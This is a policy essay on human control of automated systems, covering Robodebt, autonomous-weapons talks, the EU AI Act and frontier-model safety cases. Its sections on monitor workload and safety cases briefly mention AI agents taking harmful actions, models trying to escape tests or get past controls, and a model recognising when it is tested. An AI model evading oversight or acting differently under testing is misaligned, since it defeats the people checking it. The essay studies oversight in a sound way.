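Australia's Robodebt scheme had people in charge. Before it began, officials looked into about 20,000 possible welfare overpayments a year. At its peak, the scheme sent out roughly that many notices a week, and claimants had to prove its calculations were wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old.

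Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging people's income in this way did not fit the law. In 2017 an appeals tribunal ruled against the government in several cases. The government did not appeal, which would have put the question before a court, and kept using the method on other claimants until 2019. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

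Some of the staff who handled these debts could see that the debts were wrong but could not stop the scheme, so better training would not have fixed the problem. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped it, but it promised large savings and they were reluctant to hear that it was unlawful.

### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can act like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control over it, and the system's reputation survives.

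DiNapoli gives the example of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators later found that the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. The crew hadn't realised that control of the steering had moved from one station to another. Nobody who developed the system or chose to install it is known to have faced any consequences.

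In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and said the software had not failed, although he had also said it was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the detectives should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the software companies more responsible because they put an unreliable tool into use. In 2024 the city settled the man's lawsuit by agreeing that police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match. This does more than punishing one detective would, because the rule applies to all of them.

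Requiring a human overseer can make accountability worse. If a hospital appoints a nurse to supervise 40 automated monitors, it can blame the nurse for an accident even if no one could watch that many.

### Does the human come too late?

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, thinks that by the time a decision reaches the person in the loop, it is probably too late. Pilots and missile crews rarely see the enemy directly. They rely on what computers have assembled from radar, satellites and other sensors, and have no independent way to check it. Breaking Defense gives the example of a program that wrongly attributes a North Korean cyberattack to Russia. A president could carefully consider the evidence for a week before retaliating and still attack the wrong country.

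Danzig wants engineers to build in safeguards from the start, such as software that switches itself off after a set date, and wants outside teams to look for errors. A Hoover Institution essay similarly argues that people have the least control over an autonomous weapon when an army uses it, and the most during the political decisions and early research that produce it.

The argument is convincing where the machine supplies all the evidence, but weaker where people can check for themselves, as a caseworker can by phoning a claimant. Early safeguards are limited too, because designers can't foresee every use. The Patriot's designers had years to think, but they prepared for a different war from the one in which it was used.

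DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop talking about "the loop" and adopt meaningful human control as its standard. He objects that where the loop begins is arbitrary. A driver using adaptive cruise control is "in the loop" if the task is driving the car, but only "on the loop" if the task is keeping a safe distance. The term also doesn't specify the quality of human involvement, since it covers an operator who presses a button every time a light comes on, and it draws attention away from the people who designed and tested the system.

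He proposes that control is generally meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. He would apply this standard to software that finds and recommends targets as well as to weapons. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that are not themselves weapons.

Three of the four earlier definitions DiNapoli compares also require that someone be able to intervene after an attack begins. He drops this requirement, partly because armies already use weapons that do not meet it. That is a good reason to think states would reject the stricter definition, but it does not show that the looser one gives enough control. If no one can intervene, the decision to attack rests entirely on what the commander knew at launch, and the attack cannot be stopped if a school bus arrives a minute later.

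### How many alerts can one person check?

Supervisors increasingly review alerts about what software has done instead of approving each action beforehand. Suppose a company's AI agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. An automated monitor catches 90 of those but also flags some harmless actions. The table shows what happens if one person reviews all the alerts in an eight-hour shift, and how many people the company would need if each alert took five minutes.

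| Harmless actions flagged | Alerts per reviewer per hour | Time for each alert | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers needed for five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 636 | 6 seconds | 2% | 53 |
| 2% | 261 | 14 seconds | 4% | 22 |
| 0.2% | 36 | 99 seconds | 31% | 3 |

If the monitor flags 2% of harmless actions, a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 96% of the time. Hiring 21 more people would allow enough time to review each alert, but they would still spend most of the day looking at false alarms. Making the monitor more precise reduces the workload and makes it easier for reviewers to stay alert. In all three cases, nobody sees the ten harmful actions that the monitor missed.

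People who supervise agents already approve fewer steps as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from checking everything to watching for trouble, which could be a sensible use of their attention. The data do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

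People also need to check the monitor, because a monitor that resembles the system it watches may miss the same problems. They need to inspect some of the actions it passed as well as those it flagged, and test whether it catches harmful actions they have planted.

### What a person needs in order to have control

These experiments and cases suggest six conditions for real control. An organisation can test each of them before anything goes wrong.

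| Condition | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| Time | Measure how long reviewers spend on each case and whether they catch more errors when they have longer |
| Information | Check whether reviewers have any evidence that did not come through the machine |
| Competence | Have reviewers do some cases without the machine and score the results |
| Authority to refuse | Look at how often people refuse, and what happens to them afterwards |
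| Limited scope | Compare the conditions in which the system operates with those in which engineers tested it |
| A working stop | Switch the system off on an ordinary day and see whether the organisation can cope |

People can lose skills quickly when they rely on AI. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at doctors in four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without the AI, they found growths that can become cancer in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they started using it. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. If the AI did cause the drop, these doctors were becoming less able to notice its mistakes.

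Organisations can help reviewers stay vigilant. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff check, which gives staff something to find and lets managers measure how much they miss. A benefits agency could plant wrong decisions among the cases its reviewers check. Green also cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. Officers checking targets could do the same, though they would lose some of the speed for which armies buy the software.

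An organisation can sometimes make up for one missing condition by strengthening another. For example, strict limits on what a weapon may attack can partly compensate for having no time to judge each target. But extra time does not help a reviewer who has no independent information, and neither time nor information helps one who has no authority to refuse.

Green would require government agencies to show that human oversight works, publish the evidence and get public approval before they use an algorithm for important decisions. He also argues that if a program is too unreliable to use without a supervisor, adding one rarely makes it safe. That claim goes too far as a general rule, since the staff in Allegheny County did catch many errors. But his proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. An agency that relies on reviewers to make a program safe should be able to say what share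 of the program's mistakes they catch.

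## What rules could keep weapons under human control?

Commanders have to exercise most of their control over an autonomous weapon before launch. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed rules for that control for more than a decade. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding list of principles, and in November they gave themselves two more years to turn it into an instrument.

### The two-tier approach

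Most governments that want new rules favour a *two-tier approach*, which bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the others. The bans the ICRC wants, on unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, would form the first tier. Militaries could keep the rest, such as a ship's defensive gun or a drone that hunts tanks, with limits on what the weapons attack, where and for how long.

A government can support a two-tier system, which bans some weapons and regulates others, and still want to ban almost none. Much of the argument in Geneva has been about whether to ban any weapons that existing law allows.

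### The December 2025 text

From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December 2025.

Its definition covers any weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator told it what kind of target to look for, or if the army uses it only against objects. The definition therefore includes the ship's gun and the tank-hunting drone, but not fire-and-forget missiles or software that only recommends targets.

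Delegates spent parts of two days on the definition that September, according to *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025). The wording matters partly because of the "and" in "identify, select, and engage". A government could argue that a weapon that fires at whatever trips its sensor never identifies anything, and so falls outside the rules.

The first tier forbids armies to use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It also forbids using any autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances, so a commander must be able to do both. A commander who sends a weapon to roam a city for a day may anticipate the result well enough but has not limited it. If the weapon's recognition software is untested, a tight boundary limits the damage, but the commander still cannot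 anticipate what it will hit.

Another clause prohibits states from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that no army could use lawfully, except the few they need for training and developing countermeasures. These prohibitions mostly repeat existing law, though the one on anticipating effects makes it more specific.

The second tier starts from the principle that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". To secure it, states should:

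- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself
- prevent the software from significantly changing the mission without a person, including by learning during it
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself
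- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

Treaties normally use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. Because this text uses "should", its limits on the drone's time and area would have been only recommendations even if states had adopted it word for word as a treaty.

Under the remaining clauses, states should review weapons for legality, test them in realistic conditions, train operators, reduce automation bias and investigate incidents. Each state would do this itself, without outside inspection, and could choose to share its review methods with others.

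### One drone mission

Suppose an officer wants to use a drone to attack armoured vehicles that use a road behind enemy lines at night. Jamming will cut the drone's radio link, so it has to find a target by itself. To follow the December text, the officer has to settle several questions before launch.

| Question | Setting for this mission |
|---|---|
| What may the drone attack? | Tanks and self-propelled guns |
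| Where? | A 4 km stretch of road and 500 m on either side |
| How long may it search? | 20 minutes |
| How many attacks may it make? | One |
| What may its software change in flight? | Its route, but not the targets, the boundary or the time limit |
| What happens if it finds nothing? | After 20 minutes it disarms itself and lands |

The officer also needs to know who uses the road and how often the drone mistakes a lorry for a tank in the dark. Measuring that error rate requires realistic tests.

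A rough formula shows how much the limits help. If the drone meets v civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, searches an area a for a time t, and mistakes a share p of those vehicles for tanks, then:

expected mistakes = v × a × t × p

With invented values of 0.5 for v and 1% for p, the expected number of mistaken identifications on this mission is 0.5 × 4 × ⅓ × 0.01 = 0.0067, or about one every 150 missions. If the officer instead let the drone search 100 square kilometres for eight hours, the expected number would be four. Allowing only one attack limits the harm if the tests are wrong. If snow on the roofs made every lorry look like a tank, for example, the drone could still destroy only one.

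However, small risks add up, and an army that flew 200 missions like this one should expect to hit one or two civilian vehicles. The December text refers to the scale of the operation, so a commander who follows it should consider the combined risk of all 200 missions.

The text also allows a weapon that nobody can call back, since a drone that disables itself when its time runs out would satisfy the clause on deactivation. If refugees start walking along the road ten minutes after launch, the officer cannot call the drone back, which falls short of meaningful human control.

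### What changed by September 2026

In den Bosch's team issued three more versions before the final report, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The experts adopted the report by consensus. The official date of adoption is 4 September, but In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock" that evening, and the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day.

The definition became stronger when In den Bosch put on record that it depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function, according to the UN transcript. An army therefore could not exempt a drone by calling its hunting mode a secondary feature. He also distinguished between a class of targets, such as tanks, and a particular formation that the people planning the attack have chosen. Under this reading, a drone that looks for any tank is autonomous, but one sent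 against six tanks parked by a bridge may not be.

Most of the other changes made the text weaker.

| Subject | December 2025 text | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Making and transferring weapons | States refrain if no army could use the weapon lawfully | Removed |
| Targets | Military objects only | Removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Design and development | Designers and developers take the rules into account | Removed |
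| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | The law of armed conflict |
| Understanding the weapon | Commanders and operators understand its limits and effects | It must be possible to understand its use and effects |

Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that follows the autonomous weapons talks, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. Diplomats told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months and that Washington had formally asked at least six countries to support it (Military Times, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026).

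In den Bosch gave a different reason for dropping the clause on making and transferring weapons. Some delegations refused "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already have. He also said in the transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that he changed the clause on understanding because understanding is difficult to ensure. He has a point, but an army could now satisfy the clause by issuing a clear manual, even if nobody reads it.

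The July draft went further than the December text by requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch notes that the final report contains none of those words. This is probably the most damaging deletion, because commanders would need tests of predictability and reliability to know what a weapon is likely to do.

Even this consensus was weak, as Turkey joined it on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations and does not require constant human control of a weapon. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the report "the floor", not the ceiling, in the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

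### The Red Cross's two demands

The ICRC wanted states to use the draft as a basis for negotiations, but also wanted two additions that go beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for both.

The first rule would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or that use target profiles representing people. This closely follows the Ottawa treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. A drone could still attack a tank with soldiers inside, because the drone's target profile represents the tank.

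The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, but they may look much like soldiers who are fighting. The ICRC also expects that if armies developed these weapons, police forces, criminals and armed groups would get them too.

Armies would give up a lot under this ban, since soldiers on foot are among the main targets of small drones in Ukraine. They could still attack soldiers with piloted drones, but jamming can stop those. The ban also cannot depend on whether a drone can recognise people, because ordinary vision software already does that, and a careful designer would use it to avoid hitting people.

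The second demand would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. IHL also lets armies attack civilian objects that have become military through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. A weapon that an officer launched at the bus at noon might hit it when civilians are aboard, but a tank would still be a military target.

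This would protect many civilians, but it would favour some armies over others. A force that moves its ammunition in ordinary vans would be safe from autonomous drones, while one that uses armoured carriers would not. The rule might also encourage armies to use more civilian vehicles, which would make those vehicles more dangerous for everyone. A government that accepted the rule could still use piloted drones and artillery against the vans.

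### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and made no progress on its first day. Russia blocked the agenda because it objected to the role of observers, including the EU and campaign groups, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of each session, and that no other state supported it.

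Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no need for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept, as the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows.

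The delegates finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Anews reported that they gave the expert group, whose work resumes in 2027, two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", as the conference president, Julien Thöni, explained. The word "elaborate" leaves open whether the result will be a treaty or a set of guidelines.

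This goes further than the previous mandate, which required the group only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". It is shorter than the American plan and keeps a treaty possible. But in 2028 any of the CCW's 128 members can block an instrument or refuse to make it binding. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

Support for a treaty has grown. When the previous review conference failed to open negotiations in 2021, 40 countries had called for new law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, including a majority of CCW members (70). The United States also proposed a non-binding code of conduct as an alternative in 2021, which would have taken two years to discuss.

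### A treaty without consensus

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block it. In October 2026 its disarmament committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

The resolution does not oblige anyone to negotiate, and governments gave up little by voting for it. That may be why many more states backed it than the roughly 100 that wanted binding rules in Geneva a month later. Still, the vote shows that supporters could probably win a vote on a treaty.

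The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, is a precedent for adopting rules without consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. Willing states could also negotiate a treaty separately, as others did for mines and cluster munitions.

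The countries most likely to use autonomous weapons could stay out of a treaty. The CCW's members include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine. A treaty that none of them joined would not have stopped the drone in Zaporizhzhia. Countries near Russia would also hesitate to give up a weapon that Russia kept, as their withdrawals from the mine treaty suggest.

Such a treaty could still have some effect in countries that don't join it. The American company Textron stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, although the United States had never joined the ban, partly because political pressure had made them hard to sell. But in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells from its old stocks. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage big arms companies and investors, but it would have less effect on a workshop that fits small computers to drones.

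Supporters therefore have good reason to use the two years of talks in Geneva, provided they prepare an alternative for 2028. The threat of a vote elsewhere gives the United States and Russia a reason to offer concessions. If the talks fail anyway, a treaty limited to weapons that target people would restrict its members less than one that regulated every autonomous weapon.

### National policies and political declarations

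The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Nobody has to approve each attack, but a weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt an operator for further input. American forces already work under limits much like those in the Geneva text.

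Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces use them. Automatic defences that an operator supervises, such as those that protect ships and bases, are exempt. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

The directive has more practical force than anything states have agreed in Geneva, because American officers must obey it. But a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking other countries or Congress. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any changes within 30 days, which would at least make it hard to abandon the rules quietly.

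In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Those states promise legal reviews, training, testing and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost support. The summits produce voluntary statements, which countries can agree to and abandon more easily than treaties. The United States and China both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed the next document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China were not among them.

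### Nuclear launch

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement that a person act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The vaguer understanding Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 might extend this idea to other weapons.

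The Biden–Xi statement is not a treaty and includes no inspections. It may hold anyway, since no president or party leader has much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. The pressure to automate launches would come from fear that an enemy's first strike could kill the leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, but it reportedly left the final launch decision to officers in a bunker.

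Even if humans control launch, leaders still depend on machines for their evidence, which is the problem Danzig raised. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. A president with ten minutes to decide might have no similar reason to doubt a warning.

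The 2022 promise was better in this respect because it covered actions critical to *informing* a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out. An early version of the American political declaration contained similar language, but the November 2023 version did not. The nuclear powers could restore that language and commit to confirming any warning through a second system that shares no software with the first.

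### Components and suppliers

Export controls are legally binding, but only on companies and resellers, and they did not keep small computers out of the drones in Zaporizhzhia. The controls can still raise an army's costs, delay its production and help investigators trace who supplied a part.

Suppliers can also refuse to sell. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in 2022, but both armies kept using large numbers of its drones. An AI supplier has more control if the customer must use the supplier's servers. However, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government may punish a company for insisting on limits.

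OpenAI has published part of its agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement bars using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This protection is limited because Directive 3000.09 does not require human control of every attack. OpenAI says that later changes to the policy would not loosen the agreement, but a court might have to decide whether that is correct.

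Armies may do more good through their own purchasing contracts. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute have pointed out that when armies buy a weapon, they specify what its operators can see and control. Adding a time limit or a record of each mission is much easier at that stage than after thousands of drones have reached the front.

| Measure | Is it binding? | Who is covered? | How could anyone check? |
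|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 report | No | 128 CCW members | National reviews and investigations |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Pentagon | US forces | Internal reviews and reports to Congress |
| Political declaration | No | More than 50 states, without Russia or China | States' own reports |
| REAIM documents | No | Signatories, which differ at each summit | No formal system |
| Biden–Xi statement | No | The United States and China | Published doctrine and talks between officers |
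| Export controls | Yes | Companies and resellers | Customs records and parts from wreckage |
| Suppliers' terms | Yes, as contracts | The supplier and its customer | Usage records, if the supplier can see them |

### Checking a software setting

A drone that needs a pilot's approval and one that attacks by itself can be the same machine with different settings. The September definition partly solves this problem by counting a drone as autonomous if it can attack by itself, even when its operator has turned that mode off. But an army can still change the software after inspectors leave, a difficulty that Scharre and Lamberth pointed out.

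Wreckage sometimes provides evidence of whether a pilot was controlling a drone. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators relied on missing antennas and on code that Russia had not encrypted. Russia could encrypt the code in the next version. A missing antenna doesn't by itself show that a drone had no pilot, because pilots can steer many of the drones in Ukraine through a thin optical fibre instead of by radio.

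Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a more systematic method in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, including who ordered it. It would give an outside body only a *hash*, a short code calculated from the record. Changing even one digit of the record would produce a different code. If someone later alleged that an attack was unlawful, the army would hand over the record, and the outside body would recalculate the code and compare it with the original to see whether anyone had altered the record.

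This would suit the Geneva limits well. The officer in the earlier example chooses the targets, area and duration before launch, so the control station could record them even though the drone destroys itself. The army would not have to reveal its source code, a requirement Turkey has said it will not accept. The army could still leave some attacks out of the records, but investigators who found a drone with no matching record would have evidence of a violation.

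Without such records, outsiders can check some rules much more easily than others. Only the army's files could show whether a 20-minute limit was kept, while anyone who reaches the site can see whether a drone hit a tank, a bus or a person. The ICRC's two demands are therefore the easiest parts of the proposals to monitor, although investigators would still have to show that no pilot was involved. One burned-out bus might be a mistake, but the army would find that much harder to claim if drones without pilots had hit buses in 30 towns.

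## What rules could keep civilian AI under human control?

Civilian rules can go further than weapons rules in checking how people supervise AI, because a regulator can usually make a benefits agency or a software company open its files, while an army can keep its targeting records secret. Civilian rules can also apply earlier, to the companies that develop AI, the chips those companies need and the speed at which they work. The EU has some of the most detailed rules of this kind, though it has postponed the ones on human oversight.

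### Human oversight in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the AI Act's main rule on oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides benefit claims. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
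- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar

As an extra safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border guards where it would be disproportionate, so the second check may be missing when a mistake could lead to an arrest.

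The AI Act also places duties on organisations that use high-risk AI, as set out in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the regulator.

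These duties cover most of what a supervisor needs for real control, but they do not mention time. An agency could give a trained official 20 seconds per case and claim to have complied, though a court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time to think. The oversight articles also do not require the agency to measure how many mistakes its officials catch.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, postponed all of this in July. The rules will apply to uses such as hiring and benefits from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Legislators said compliance was harder than they had expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your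 rights are not* (2026) that the change weakened the Act before its main safeguards had taken effect. Companies can't easily follow unfinished standards, but the delay also gives organisations 16 more months to become dependent on systems that weren't designed for oversight.

Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their developers significantly change the design. A recruitment program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the oversight rules for years, and its developer would have a reason not to improve it. However, public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed.

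Some software with a large effect on people's lives falls outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples from benefits offices. A program that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk, and so is one that only flags applications for a fraud check. A program that summarises medical reports for a caseworker is exempt, as long as the caseworker must also read the relevant parts of the reports. The exemption depends on that reading, which a busy caseworker with a good summary may stop doing.

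Australia's Robodebt scheme would probably have fallen outside the Act too, because the Act defines AI as software that *infers* how to produce its output, and Robodebt used only simple arithmetic. A government that wants to prevent another Robodebt needs rules for automated decisions in general.

### Appeals and manual fallbacks

Data protection law comes closer to doing this, because its limits on fully automated decisions apply whether or not the software counts as AI. In the EU, these limits are in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which guarantees human review when a company relies on a contract or consent to justify such a decision. When a benefits agency acts under a national law, that law sets the safeguards, so claimants' rights vary between countries.

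An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* counts a decision as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". But Britain loosened its rules in other ways. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a change that took effect on 5 February 2026, from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards.

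The EU has also considered loosening its rules. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft from the member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22, but the wider data protection package was still going through the legislature in July 2026.

Reviewing only the decisions people appeal takes far fewer staff than checking every decision. If claimants contest 5% of an agency's 7,000 daily decisions, 25 reviewers could spend half an hour on each contested case. Giving every case six minutes would take 100 reviewers. Appeals also bring in evidence that did not come through the machine, because claimants know what they earned. But many people never appeal, because they don't realise the decision is wrong, can't face the paperwork or assume that the government must be right.

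The AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of significant decisions by high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. An explanation can help people decide whether to contest a decision. The right will probably have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

An appeal can correct one decision, but an agency that wants to stop using a system needs another way to do the work. The AI Act does not require one. Its article on robustness only allows developers to provide backup or fail-safe plans, and a backup could be a second computer rather than a person who knows how to assess a claim.

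European banks already have a stricter duty under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. They must keep tested plans for leaving a technology supplier that supports a critical function. Legislators could extend this duty to hospitals and benefits agencies, and require them to be able to do some of their work without AI. These organisations would have to pay people for skills they rarely use, and would lose some efficiency on days when staff practise working without AI. They might also comply only on paper, with written procedures that no current employee has ever followed, so an inspector would need to watch a drill.

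### Safety cases, audits and licences

Customers can't check most of what matters about a frontier model, such as whether it would help someone build a weapon or try to escape from a test. Several proposals would require the developer to show that the model is safe enough before customers use it.

A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make:

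- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- It might be able to, but the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one.
- It could get past the controls, but there is good evidence that it would not try.
- A trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe.

The first argument is the easiest to test, but it gets harder to defend as models improve. The third is difficult to make when a model can tell it is being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra often could. For the strongest models, developers therefore have to rely heavily on the second argument and show that their monitors and network restrictions would work against a model trying to defeat them.

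OpenAI has begun using safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The first review is more novel, since companies now use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

Safety cases can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake in a release could easily make the same assumption.

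Outside audits are one way to guard against this. They work best if the auditor can inspect internal models and records, and if the company can't drop an auditor who finds problems and hire a more lenient one. But audits are slow compared with AI development. By the time a thorough three-month inspection ends, the company might have already replaced the model.

Incident reports let a regulator and other developers learn from a failure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has similar deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting is a small burden, but a company can only report what it has noticed and understood.

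A licence would go further, because a developer could not train or release a model without permission. China has something close to this for public chatbots, which must pass a security assessment before launch. The United States has only a voluntary scheme. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that in June President Trump ordered arrangements for the government to examine frontier models before release, if the companies agree.

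Licensing is the option most open to the objection that rules protect big companies. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, summarise the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often ends up serving the industry it regulates, because a few large firms care more about each rule than millions of consumers do. This could happen to a licensing office without corruption, because the office would need people who understand frontier models, and nearly all of them work, or would like to work, for the companies that want licences. Carvão and colleagues also warn that firms may move to countries with looser rules. Requiring licences only from the few companies that train the largest models would spare start-ups, but the office would still depend on industry experts.

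### The EU's powers over frontier developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, explains. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

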